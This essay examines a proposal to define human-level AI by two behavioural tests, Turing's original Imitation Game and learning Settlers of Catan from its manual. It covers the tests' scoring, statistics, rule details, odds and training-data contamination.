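# Two behavioural tests for human-level AI: Turing's Imitation Game and learning a board game from its manual

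## What the two tests are and what they try to define

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to learn and perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones its builders never had in mind, unlike a program that only plays chess. People have long disagreed about how to recognise such a system. Under one proposal, a system counts as a human-level AGI if it passes two tests. The first is the Imitation Game as the British mathematician Alan Turing originally described it in 1950, a three-player game in which an interrogator asks written questions and the machine takes the part of a man pretending to be a woman. The second is to learn a new board game, such as the building and trading game Settlers of Catan, by reading the manual.

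An examiner who ran these tests would record only what the system wrote and which moves it made. The examiner would not consider how the system works inside or whether it experiences anything while conversing or playing.

### "General" and "human-level"

A system is general if it can learn and do many different things, and human-level if it matches people across that range. *What is AGI?*, published in 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, illustrates the difference between generality and a collection of skills with an imagined "Kludge AI". Engineers combine the best narrow programs of the day into a system that is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. Any particular person has a rather similar profile, but the Kludge AI can't handle more or less arbitrary problems in unfamiliar settings, or apply what it learned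 in one field to another. A long list of present skills is therefore not enough to show that a system is general, and one would also want to see it learn something new.

"Human-level" is ambiguous about which human is meant. Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, defines artificial general intelligence in *how to test for artificial general intelligence* as AI that can do any intellectual task that a human can. If "a human" means humanity as a whole, no individual could meet that standard. The problem is easier to see in a board game, where a beginner and a champion play very differently. Manifold's *Chance off-the-shelf AI system can play as well as casual player*, a question on a prediction market, uses a player between those two levels. Forecasters bet on whether an AI system that receives the rules of an arbitrary turn-based board game will match someone who often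 plays similar games and has played this one for several hours, but has never studied its strategy. This is very close to the game test.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on contests between people and game programs, raises a more radical objection. It argues that no such contest could ever be fair in the way needed to show human-level intelligence, because anything human-level in a meaningful sense would have to be human, or very nearly so, in body, mind and social setting. This is a strong objection to headlines about a machine that beats a champion, since the machine may have played more games than a person could in a lifetime. It is a weaker objection to a pass mark that ordinary people reach after an evening with the manual, because the people and the system have had roughly equal practice and the examiner needs to know only whether the system gets as far as they do.

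### Why anyone would define AGI by behaviour

Turing began his paper with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define "think". He reasoned that if the word's meaning lay in common usage, the question would have to be settled by an opinion poll, which he found absurd. "I shall replace the question by another", he wrote in the opening, which RPI's *The Turing Test* reprints. The new question was about how well a machine could do in a game.

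Defining machine intelligence by its mechanism would have been awkward for Turing, and it still is. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, stresses in *The Turing Test* (2024) that the test is independent of architecture, so the machine could be a large neural network or a quantum computer. Turing even wanted to admit machines that work but whose makers cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they built them by a largely experimental method (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*). That fairly describes today's neural networks, whose builders set up a training procedure and then try to find out what it produced. Defining AGI by its inner workings would first require an agreed theory of which workings produce intelligence.

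Inner experience is even harder to use, because no instrument detects it. People credit one another with thought based on what they say and do, and a behavioural test applies the same standard to machines.

Scholars disagree about what the behaviour is supposed to establish, and Proudfoot distinguishes three readings of Turing. On the behaviourist reading, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. On the inductive reading, success is evidence that the machine imitates, or perhaps duplicates, the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. On the response-dependence reading, which Proudfoot has defended, a machine thinks if the people in the game react to it as a thinker. The inductive reading carries over most easily to a board game, because hardly anyone would say that playing Catan is all there is to learning, and the players' feelings about their opponent don't affect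 whether its moves were legal.

There are also practical reasons to define AGI. *Position* (2023), a paper that sorts AI systems into levels of AGI, lists several uses for shared definitions that people can apply: comparing models, assessing risks, and giving regulators clear criteria. Ng complains in *how to test for artificial general intelligence* that "AGI" has become a term of hype, and without a precise definition it is hard to show that a company has overstated its progress.

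Attempts to pin down AGI have a poor record, though. Allen Newell and his colleagues, pioneers of AI, wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very near. Machines later overtook the best human players, but AGI did not follow. MIRI reprints both predictions, along with a caution from Newell's group that there might be a trick, as unlike human thought as the wheel is unlike the leg, that played excellent chess but taught us little about the mind. Anyone who proposes a behavioural test for AGI has to ask whether a similar trick could pass it.

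### What an operational definition is

An operational definition of a property specifies an observable procedure and the result that counts as having the property. The idea goes back to Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every known gauge broke down at these pressures, so he had to invent new ways to measure them. In 1927 he drew the drastic conclusion that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009).

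Few philosophers now accept this. If a concept were nothing more than its method of measurement, it would make no sense to ask whether the method measured the right thing. A milder version survives in psychology. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, treated hunger as the time since the last feeding because he needed something he could control in an experiment, but he never denied that hunger is a feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later psychologists also used such definitions as provisional tools that leave part of the meaning open.

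A school might decide that a child "can swim" if she covers fifty metres of a pool without help. Two instructors who apply that rule will agree about almost every child. A child's father may still object that fifty metres of warm, still water doesn't show how she would manage in the sea, and his objection makes sense because "can swim" means more than the school's rule. Similarly, if "AGI" simply meant passing an Imitation Game and learning a board game, nobody could sensibly ask whether a system that had done both was generally intelligent. People would still ask, so the proposal is better taken in Tolman's way than in Bridgman's.

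Bridgman also held that two sets of operations strictly define two concepts, and that scientists may use one name for both only where the results agree over the range in which both methods work. A ruler and a light beam both measure "length" because they give the same number where both apply. A conversation and a board game have no common number to compare, and the proposal combines them because they are meant to detect different things. This is legitimate, but if systems often passed one test and failed the other, that would be a reason to suspect that "AGI" was covering two abilities that do not belong under one name.

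### Necessary condition, sufficient condition, evidence

How much passing a test proves depends on whether the test is a *necessary* condition for an ability, a *sufficient* condition, or only *evidence* of it. Staying afloat is necessary for being able to swim, but some people who can float can't swim. Swimming across a lake is sufficient, though many swimmers couldn't do it. Wet hair and a damp towel are only evidence. They make it more likely that someone can swim, but they could also come from a shower.

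The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* explains that, on the standard account, necessary and sufficient conditions are converses. If crossing the lake is sufficient for being able to swim, then being able to swim is necessary for crossing the lake. We can infer that someone can swim from the fact that she crossed the lake, but she got across because she could already swim. Likewise, a test of intelligence gives us grounds for inferring an ability but does not create it.

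A strict definition has to be both necessary and sufficient, and it is doubtful that passing the Imitation Game is even necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie or pretend. An interrogator could identify it by asking whether it was a machine, so it would fail the game however intelligent it was. According to Proudfoot, Turing took success in the game as sufficient for thinking but never as necessary, and he said that he did not want to give a definition. A proposal that withholds the name AGI from every system that fails the game therefore treats passing as necessary, which Turing did not.

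People also dispute whether passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber thinks philosophers have come to regard the test as hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition. But he adds in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that if a machine passed a full-scale version, only "orneriness" would keep people from calling it intelligent. One way to reconcile these views is to treat a pass as evidence, which can be weak or strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours this reading, on which success should raise one's confidence by an amount that depends on the length of the questioning, the skill of the people involved and the number of games. The reading also suits the board game, where one lucky win over beginners is weak evidence and a run of competent games is much stronger evidence.

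### Why a conversation and an unfamiliar game

One reason to pair the tests is that a short Imitation Game does little to test learning. The interrogator may raise almost any subject, so the conversation samples a player's language, general knowledge and reasoning. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, lists four abilities that a computer needs in order to pass: remembering, recognising, reasoning and learning. But most questions in a short conversation draw on knowledge and skills the player already had, so a player who learned nothing during the exchange might still do well.

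In the board game test, the manual supplies the facts, and the player has to turn them into legal and sensible moves. According to a talk published by AI Engineer, the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is a matter of how efficiently one acquires new skills. By that definition, an unfamiliar game tests intelligence much more directly than small talk does. An article in Scientific American proposes a similar "Gardner test", in which a system would have to play any game from its rules, without prior data, and follow those rules exactly.

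In the board-game test, the manual matters more than the game. Machines are already the best players of backgammon, chess and Go, as *Learning to Play* notes, but a program can reach that level through enormous practice at a single game. Games have also lost some of their standing as a route to AGI, which *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) connects with the rise of language models.

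This division of labour is a hypothesis, and the two tests overlap. An interrogator with enough time could explain an invented game during the conversation and ask both hidden players for their next move, and reading a manual takes a good command of language. The game test adds information only if some systems that converse convincingly cannot play new games competently.

### Language models and contamination

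The difference between what a system already has and what it can learn is especially hard to define for a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots. An LLM is a neural network, a set of adjustable numerical connections, that engineers train on large amounts of text called the training data. During training, the network predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next fragment and adjusts the connections to make that fragment more probable. Researchers call this process self-supervised because each passage supplies its own right answers, so nobody has to label the text by hand. After training, a user can give the model a new document, such as a game manual, and the model can use it in its replies without any change to its connections. For an LLM, "learning a game from the manual" usually means using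 the manual in this way.

Contamination is the presence of a test's content, or close copies of it, in the training data, so that a high score may reflect recall. The problem is fairly mild for a conversation test, because a player is supposed to know already how people talk. It is fundamental for the game test, because the player is supposed to learn the game from the manual. Catan has been on sale since 1995, and its rules and much advice on playing it are on the web, so a model that plays it well after reading the manual may have hardly needed the manual.

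Contamination also weakens the argument that two tests are safer than one. Suppose a system without general intelligence has a one-in-five chance of passing each test. If the two chances are independent, it has a one-in-twenty-five chance of passing both. But if it passes both for the same reason, because its training data included many human conversations and pages about Catan, its chance of passing both stays close to one in five.

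## What Turing's original Imitation Game specifies

The Imitation Game, as Turing (1950) describes it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts as a game for three people: a man (A), a woman (B), and an interrogator of either sex (C). The interrogator sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. After questioning them, the interrogator must say which is the man and which is the woman, and may not answer "I can't tell". The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator answer correctly.

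In Turing's example, the interrogator asks X about the length of his or her hair. If X is the man, he might answer that his hair is shingled and the longest strands are about nine inches. Turing thought the woman's best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that the interrogator shouldn't listen to the other player, but this doesn't help her, because the man can write the same. The players type their answers so that their voices don't give them away, ideally over a teleprinter between the two rooms. Alternatively, an intermediary can repeat the questions and answers. Turing occasionally called the hidden players "witnesses", and researchers who run such games still use the term.

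A machine then takes the man's place. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator will now "decide wrongly as often" as when a man and a woman play.

### The pass mark and the prediction

The misidentification rate is the share of games in which the interrogator decides wrongly. Turing compares the rate when a man plays A with the rate when the machine does. The machine passes if its rate is at least as high as the men's, so an examiner can't know the pass mark until some men have played. If men fool the interrogator in 30% of their games, for example, the machine must do so in at least 30% of its own.

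In the same paper, Turing said he believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) to play the game very well. An average interrogator would then have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning, so the machine would fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time. The 30% figure is part of this prediction, though it is easy to mistake for the test's pass mark.

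This was a forecast of how well computers would play by about the year 2000. Turing presented it as his own belief, eight pages after the comparative question, and went on to defend the use of conjectures in science. The forecast doesn't depend on how well men do, so a machine can fulfil it and fail the test, or pass the test without fulfilling it. If men fool the interrogator in 45% of games and the machine does so in 35%, the forecast has come true, but the machine fails because it plays worse than the men. If men succeed in 10% of games and the machine in 12%, the machine passes, but the forecast remains unfulfilled.

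### Chess in 1948 and a jury in 1952

Turing's first imitation game used chess. He described it in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report that was not published in his lifetime. Temtsin and Bartneck quote the passage in full in *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026). The game involves three men. A and C are "rather poor chess players", and B operates a "paper machine", a chess program that exists only as written instructions, which B works through by hand. C plays against either A or the paper machine from another room, and Turing thought C might find it quite difficult to tell which. He added that he had done a less idealised version of the experiment, but he gave no count of games or verdicts, so this is more an anecdote than a result.

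Temtsin and Bartneck explain the requirement that the human players be poor by pointing to studies in which weaker players relied more on searching through possible moves and stronger players relied more on recognising familiar positions. A poor player would therefore choose moves more like a machine does, and Temtsin and Bartneck read the game as one in which the human comes to resemble the machine. A simpler explanation is that Turing's paper machine played only a "not very bad" game, so a strong human opponent would have been easy to tell from it. The passage is too short to show which explanation is right. Under either one, A doesn't have to pretend to be anything, and Turing added deception only in the 1950 game.

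At the end of the 1948 report, Turing also wrote that we have little temptation to imagine intelligence in a thing if we can explain and predict its behaviour. On this view, whether something seems intelligent depends partly on who is watching, which helps to explain why all his versions of the test include a human judge. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* argues further that Turing's remarks in an earlier presentation of the test rule out a behaviourist reading.

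In January 1952 Turing described the test again in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* In this version, a jury replaces the single interrogator. Its members should not be experts on machines, and each jury judges "quite a number of times". Sometimes the hidden witness is a man, so a jury that always answers "machine" will sometimes be wrong.

The jury questions one witness at a time, so the machine's success rate is hard to interpret unless the examiner also reports how often juries accepted the men. An interrogator who faces two witnesses and guesses at random will be wrong half the time, but a jury that faces one witness may be suspicious and reject nearly everybody, including real men. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman (2000), in *Turing Test*, a survey of fifty years of debate, think that comparing the machine with someone is sure to affect the verdict,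 though they leave open whether it makes the machine's task easier or harder.

### Does the machine imitate a woman or a human?

Read literally, the 1950 game requires the machine to pass for a woman, because that was player A's task before the machine took over. In Popular Science's *Lie Like A Lady*, Karl MacDorman, a professor of human-computer interaction at Indiana University, says that Turing proposed a game in which a man and a computer compete at pretending to be a woman, and never proposed a test in which a computer pretends to be human.

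A good deal of evidence suggests that Turing did not mean the computer to impersonate a woman. Later in the paper he restated his question with a man in the part of B, and it makes little sense for the interrogator to look for a woman when none is playing. In his introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), the philosopher Jack Copeland adds that Turing said in 1952 that the machine has to "try and pretend to be a man", and that in 1951 he wrote of imitating a brain, without mentioning gender. Copeland concludes that Turing probably did not intend the computer to play a woman. Turing's sample questions also support this reading, as Saygin and colleagues note, since few people would try to discover someone's sex by asking about poetry, arithmetic and chess.

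In *Turing's Two Tests for Intelligence*, Sterrett (1999) argued that Turing's paper contains two tests, which he presented as equivalent but which can give different results. She made no claim about which one he had in mind. In what she calls the Original Imitation Game Test, a man and a machine each try to pass as a woman, in separate games, and the examiner compares how often each succeeds. In the Standard Turing Test, the interrogator questions a machine and a man, who answers as himself, side by side and has to say which is which.

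Sterrett prefers the original game, partly because it makes the man think. A great deal of ordinary talk is habit. To pass as a woman, the man has to notice when his habitual answer would give him away, suppress it and invent a better one, and the machine has to do the same. Gender is not essential to this. In *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test* (2020), Sterrett compares the game with *To Tell the Truth*, a television show in which two impostors and one genuine contestant all claimed to be the same person. In one episode the genuine contestant was a professional sponge diver. When a panellist asked about the most dangerous enemy under water, an impostor answered "our carelessness". Pressed for a living creature, he mentioned sharks and barracuda, "but nothing really". Three of the four panellists voted for him. He seems to have known little about sponge diving but had a good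 sense of what the panel would believe.

She also values the original game because a machine can do better than the man in it. If men succeed in 1% of games and the machine in 3%, the machine has beaten the men at a task that was equally artificial for both. An interrogator in the Standard Turing Test could also pick the machine as the human more than half the time, but this would show that the interrogator had a mistaken idea of how people talk, not that the machine was better than the man at being human.

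Her remaining argument is that the original game's result depends less on the interrogator's skill. In the Standard Turing Test, the result depends directly on how well the interrogator can spot machines. In the original game, a shrewd interrogator will catch more men as well as more machines, so the comparison between them tends to remain valid. This requires the interrogator to be shrewd in general. Someone who knows a trick for exposing computers, but none for exposing men, will lower the machine's success rate without changing the men's.

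Copeland's reading combines parts of both tests. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, had called the man-woman game a red herring, and Copeland replies that it is part of the scoring. The examiner first measures how often interrogators go wrong when a man imitates a woman, then how often they go wrong when a computer imitates a human, and compares the two. This explains why Turing included the man-woman game without requiring the machine to imitate a woman. The drawback is that the man and the machine no longer do the same task. If men are bad at passing as women, the machine gets a low pass mark for a reason unrelated to passing as human.

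Saygin and colleagues see the woman as a neutral point against which the examiner can measure the two impostors, the man and the machine. That is close to Sterrett's view of the scoring. They also observe that most later writers ignore the gender question. Since the AGI proposal specifies the game as Turing originally described it, the natural way to run it is Sterrett's original version, in which men and machines play the same part against women.

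### What free questioning can probe

Turing thought that questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. In another, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing didn't comment on the error there, but later in the paper he explained that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away. The witness also solves a small chess problem, taking 15 seconds to find the move that gives checkmate.

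A longer exchange shows better how much a witness may need to know to answer a few questions. The interrogator asks about a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day, and wants to know whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness answers that it wouldn't scan, which takes a sense of the rhythm of English. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one, which takes knowledge of what people find flattering. The interrogator then gets the witness to agree that Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character, reminds one of Christmas, and argues that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The witness replies that the interrogator can't be serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one. To give this reply, the witness has to recognise the book, follow the argument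 and find the flaw in it.

That last remark is a social inference, a judgement about what another person knows, wants or intends. The machine has to make such inferences throughout the game to work out what the interrogator suspects and which answer would remove the suspicion. The machine doesn't need a body, because Turing let the witnesses brag about their charms or strength as much as they liked, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations".

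Free questioning allows such probing but does not guarantee it, because the range of abilities a game tests depends on what the interrogator asks. An interrogator who spends five minutes on hobbies and the weather will learn little about a witness's reasoning. One who believes the task is to find the woman may ask mostly about clothes and childhood.

### What Turing left open

Turing left out many details that anyone running the test would have to supply, because he wasn't writing instructions for an experiment. He considered the suggestion of trying the game at once, with a number of interrogators and "statistics compiled" on their verdicts, and answered that he was asking about imaginable computers rather than existing ones.

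Turing didn't specify how long the questioning should last, how many games to play, or how to choose the men and women. The five-minute limit and the "average interrogator" appear only in his forecast. More time should help the interrogator, but it may not help equally against men and machines. A man with a sister might be able to pretend to be a woman for an hour, while a program with few evasions might run out of them after ten minutes.

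Turing also didn't say whether the interrogator knows that one of the players may be a machine. He probably assumed so, because he discussed the worry that an interrogator could identify the machine by setting arithmetic problems, which nobody would do to tell a man from a woman. An interrogator who doesn't know may assume that a strange answer came from a strange person. Whether the interrogator knows could easily affect the result more than the length of the game does.

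The men's performance needs measuring too. *Testing the Turing Test* (2004) reports an experiment in which men consistently failed at Turing's game. If that is typical, the comparative pass mark may be very low, and a machine could reach it without being at all convincing. Sterrett's figures of 1% for the man and 3% for the machine fairly illustrate how a machine might beat a man, but an examiner would learn very little about either from one success in a hundred against three. A sensible examiner would look for men who are reasonably good at the game and give them time to prepare.

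### How many games the comparison needs

Suppose an examiner runs 100 games with men playing A and 100 with a machine playing A. The men fool the interrogator in 30 games and the machine in 28. The machine fails under a literal reading of Turing's criterion, but the difference is so small that another 200 games might easily reverse it.

A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions of the experiment, captures the true difference about 95% of the time. For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from $n$ independent games, the interval extends on either side of the observed difference by approximately

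$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

With rates of 0.30 and 0.28 and 100 games each, the margin of error is 0.126, or about 13 percentage points. The machine's rate was 2 points below the men's, so the interval runs from about 15 points below to 11 points above. The examiner can't rule out that the machine is much worse than the men or noticeably better.

To narrow the interval to 5 points either way, the examiner would need about 630 games in each arm, or 650 to allow for a few abandoned games, making 1,300 in all. The formula also assumes that the games are independent. If ten interrogators each play 65 games in each arm, their personal habits will affect many verdicts at once, and the real uncertainty will probably be larger.

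Even 1,300 games might be inconclusive. If the machine were still 2 points behind, the interval would run from about 7 points below the men to 3 above. No finite number of games can prove that two rates are exactly equal, so the examiner has to decide beforehand how large a shortfall to tolerate. Turing's "as often" doesn't specify one. For example, the machine might pass if the interval ruled out a shortfall of 5 points or more. With an observed gap of 2 points, the interval could then extend only 3 points either way, which would take about 1,760 games in each arm.

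A fixed pass mark requires far fewer games. The examiner needs no games with men, and about 310 games are enough to measure a machine's rate of 28% to within 5 points. After only 100 games, the interval around that rate runs from 19% to 37%. The whole interval is below 50%, but it includes 30%, so the examiner couldn't tell whether the machine had reached a 30% mark.

A fixed pass mark is hard to interpret in the original game. In the Standard Turing Test, 50% has a natural meaning, because an interrogator who is wrong half the time can't tell the machine from the person. In the original game, the men in this example reached only 30%, so a 50% mark would require the machine to do far better than they did. A 30% mark, borrowed from Turing's forecast, happens to match these men's rate, but other men or other interrogators would produce a different rate. Careless interrogators might raise the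 machine's rate from 28% to 40%, well above the 30% mark, without any improvement in the machine. They would probably raise the men's rate too, perhaps to 43%, so Turing's comparison of the machine with the men would give about the same result as before.

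## What learning Catan from its manual demands

The game test needs no interrogator, because the rules determine who has won. The proposal's example is Settlers of Catan, now called Catan. Three or four people compete to settle an imaginary island, usually in 60 to 90 minutes. *Game Rules & Almanac*, by the game's designer, Klaus Teuber, gives newcomers a one-page overview, about five pages of rules, and an alphabetical almanac for questions that come up during play.

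### The rules

The island consists of 19 hexagonal tiles. Hills produce brick, forests lumber, pastures wool, fields grain and mountains ore. One tile is desert and produces nothing. Each of the other 18 has a number from 2 to 12, except 7. Players build settlements on the corners of tiles and roads along the edges, and everyone starts with two of each.

On each turn, a player rolls two dice. Everyone with a settlement touching a tile that shows the total takes one card of that tile's resource, or two if the settlement has been upgraded to a city. The player who rolled may then trade, and finally build.

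| Purchase | Cost | Victory points |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 1 brick, 1 lumber | None directly |
| Settlement | 1 brick, 1 lumber, 1 wool, 1 grain | 1 |
| City (replaces a settlement) | 3 ore, 2 grain | 2 |
| Development card | 1 ore, 1 wool, 1 grain | 1 on some cards |

Players can trade resource cards with each other on any terms they agree on, as long as the player whose turn it is takes part. They can also trade four identical cards to the bank for one card of their choice, and a settlement at a harbour reduces the four cards to three or two.

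A roll of 7 produces no resources. Anyone with more than seven resource cards discards half of them, and the player who rolled moves a piece called the robber to another tile. That tile stops producing while the robber stands on it, and the player steals a random card from someone who has built there. Some development cards are knights, which also move the robber. The first player to use three knights gets the Largest Army card, and the first to build a continuous road of five pieces gets the Longest Road card. Each card is worth two points and passes to any player who uses more knights or builds a longer road than its holder. The first player to have ten points on their own turn wins.

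### From the rules to a sensible move

A reader of the manual first needs a model of the game that covers where everything is, who owns it, and how each action changes the position. *An Introduction to General Game Learning* outlines a program that would learn games from video. The program would identify the pieces, find the actions that have an effect, learn how the game responds, guess the goal and then make a plan. A manual makes some of this easier because it gives the goal of Catan, so the reader doesn't have to guess it. But the reader still has to turn the manual's prose and pictures into a way of working out which actions are allowed at any moment.

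Even a simple purchase requires the reader to combine rules from several places. A player who wants to build a settlement must hold the right four cards and have a road leading to an empty corner. Under the "distance rule", the neighbouring corners must be empty too. Each player has only five settlement pieces, so someone with all five on the board must turn one into a city before building another settlement.

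The rules also have exceptions. Suppose the bank has two lumber cards left, and a roll entitles Anna to two and Ben to one. Neither gets any. If only Anna were due lumber, and she were due three cards, she would get the remaining two. The five pages of rules mention this exception only in a parenthesis, and the almanac explains it.

Legal moves can still be bad ones. Two dice can land in 36 equally likely ways, of which five give a total of 6, four give 5 and four give 9. A settlement touching tiles with these three numbers therefore yields, on average,

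$$\frac{5+4+4}{36}=\frac{13}{36}$$

of a card per roll. For a settlement touching 8, 3 and 11, the figure is

$$\frac{5+2+2}{36}=\frac{9}{36}.$$

Over 36 rolls, that is 13 cards against 9. The manual includes the odds and advises players to look for 6s and 8s, but each of these settlements has one, so the reader has to add up the odds to choose between them. The playing tips on the game's official website, CATAN, describe a first game that their writer lost badly after settling between a 2, a 12 and a 3. That spot yields only 4/36 of a card per roll, or one card in nine rolls.

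The same odds help to decide when to build a city. Upgrading a settlement to a city takes five cards, adds one point and doubles the settlement's production. On the 6-5-9 spot, the extra 13/36 of a card per roll makes up for the five cards after about 14 rolls. On the 8-3-11 spot, it takes 20. A new settlement also adds one point, but because of the distance rule, a player's first new one needs at least one more road, so the total is at least six cards. The manual contains none of this arithmetic. Teuber says only that it is extremely difficult to win without cities. A reader can work out that a player without them would need all five settlements, both special cards and at least one victory point card to reach ten points.

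Two settlements with the same average income can still differ in value. The website's tips recommend a settlement that touches a 6 and an 8 over one that touches two 8s. Both yield an average of 10/36 of a card per roll, but the first pays one card on ten of the 36 possible rolls, while the second pays two cards on only five of them. The steadier income is easier to plan with. A very careful reader might also notice that neither settlement could exist on a fully random board, because the manual forbids players to put 6s and 8s on neighbouring tiles there. The same reasoning would still apply when comparing a settlement on a 5 and a 9 with one on two 5s.

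### One clause about roads

In one of the manual's examples, Emily holds the Longest Road card with a continuous road of seven pieces. Coleman builds a settlement on an empty corner along her road. According to a single sentence in the almanac, this breaks it in two, and Coleman takes the card.

Suppose Emily had eight points and Coleman six. Emily falls to six, and Coleman gains one point for the settlement and two for the card, reaching nine. Without that sentence, Emily would still lead eight to seven. A player who overlooked it would misjudge both the value of the corner and the safety of Emily's lead.

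Who gets the card depends on where the road breaks and on what everyone else has built. In the table below, Dana is another player.

| Emily's road after the break | Coleman's road | Dana's road | Holder of Longest Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 pieces | 5 | 3 | Coleman |
| 5 and 2 pieces | 5 | 3 | Emily, who keeps the card in a tie |
| 4 and 3 pieces | 5 | 5 | Nobody |
| 4 and 3 pieces | 4 | 3 | Nobody, because no road has five pieces |
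| 4 and 3 pieces | 3 | 5 | Dana |

In the last case, Dana receives two points during Coleman's turn. If they bring her to ten, she still hasn't won, because players can win only on their own turn. The others may have time to take the card from her.

Whether Coleman can break Emily's road also depends on the shape of the board. Three edges meet at most corners, so if Emily's road uses two of them, Coleman has to reach the corner along the third. But only two edges meet at a coastal corner that touches a single tile. If Emily's road runs through that corner, nobody else can reach it to break the road there. This isn't in the manual either, but it follows from rules that are. An examiner could learn a lot about a player's model of the game by asking where Emily's road is vulnerable.

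### Bargaining

In another of Teuber's examples, Pete has two lumber and three ore, and needs a brick to build a road. Beth offers him a brick for all three ore. Cooper offers him a brick for one lumber and one ore, and Pete accepts. After building the road, Pete has two ore left, whereas Beth's offer would have left him with one lumber.

Pete should also be wary of Beth because she asks for exactly three ore. A city costs three ore and two grain, so she may already have the grain. The trade would give Pete his road, but Beth might then build a city on her next turn. To see this, Pete has to work out what Beth wants and why, which is the kind of social inference a witness needs in the Imitation Game.

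According to the tips on the official website, a trade gives both partners an advantage over everyone else, and players who trade less give advantages to their opponents. Trading with someone on nine points is therefore usually a mistake, however generous the terms. The tips also recommend complaining in moderation, to attract better offers and keep the robber away.

### Learning from other people's experience

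Deokgun Park, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Arlington, distinguishes three levels of intelligence in *A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Earthworms act on instinct, rats also learn from what happens to them, and humans also learn from what happened to others, chiefly through language. Learning from a text would therefore matter a great deal on this theory. For example, someone who tries cola and likes it will choose it again, and someone who has only heard that cola is a black, sparkling drink that tasted good should also become more likely to choose it.

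Park doesn't count every useful message as this kind of learning. Suppose one dolphin could tell another that there was a shark over the reef. The listener would keep away, but it already avoided sharks and would have learned only where one was. If the message were instead "I ate a fish with a shining string, and it hurt," a dolphin that avoided baited lines from then on would have learned from another's experience.

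Most of Catan's manual fits neither case. The distance rule sets out what players may do, whereas the cola drinker learns what is worth doing. The website's story about a lost first game fits much better because it contains a situation, an action and a bad result. Readers can avoid the same mistake without losing a game themselves. An examiner could test for this by giving the story to some players and only the rules to others, then comparing where they put their first settlements.

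Under Park's stricter formal definition, an agent has human-level AI if every feasible experience has a description in symbols that would change the agent's behaviour just as much as the experience itself. People probably do not meet this standard. Hardly anyone learns to ride a bicycle from a description, and most people play Catan better after an evening of playing it than after an evening of reading the almanac. Park also acknowledges that possible experiences are unlimited, so an examiner would struggle to check them all.

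Park therefore proposes an easier test. If an agent that starts without language can acquire part of one in a suitable environment, it has the capability for human-level AI. Park supports this with a proof by induction, in which an agent that can learn one new description without relying on existing language skills can go on learning them until it has one for any experience. But the proof assumes that an agent that can learn one description can learn all the others, which is what it needs to prove. An agent that has learned "water" may never learn "mortgage". Park mentions monkeys that people have taught sign language, but nobody concludes that those monkeys could learn the rest of human language.

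In 2020 Park thought the Turing test was impractical, partly because it assumed that the agent already had language, which nobody knew how to make a machine learn. LLMs have since made reading the manual one of the easier parts of the game test. Park might still reject a text-only game of Catan, because Park wants words to be tied to sensory input and action. But the game test depends only on the more modest claim that changing one's play because of a page of text is a valuable ability.

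### Catan is no longer new

Training data is almost certainly contaminated, because Catan has been on sale since 1995. The official website has a table of dice odds and strategy tips. Lehi Innovation's *Catan* offers a summary of the rules for use with AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. A new edition doesn't help much, since the sixth has a clearer and more visual rulebook but the same core mechanics (CATAN, 2025).

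A simple check for recall is to run some games without the manual. If the model plays equally well, the results provide no evidence that it learned anything from reading.

The most thorough remedy is an unpublished game. It also takes the most effort, because someone has to design a game that works, test it on people and keep it secret. Once a model has played it on a company's servers, the examiner may no longer be able to rely on its secrecy. The game will probably resemble published ones, but that is acceptable, since people also learn by analogy. As *An Introduction to General Game Learning* points out, Texas hold 'em is easy for someone who already knows five-card draw.

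Altering the rules of Catan is easier, and the best changes make familiar advice wrong. Suppose the examiner replaces the two dice with a single twelve-sided die, so that every number is equally likely. The settlements on 6, 5 and 9 and on 8, 3 and 11 then both yield 3/12 of a card per roll, and so does the one on 2, 12 and 3, which is disastrous with two dice. The robber moves half as often, because a 7 comes up once in 12 rolls instead of once in six. A player who has understood the change will stop favouring 6s and 8s, while one who is reciting advice about Catan will keep favouring them.

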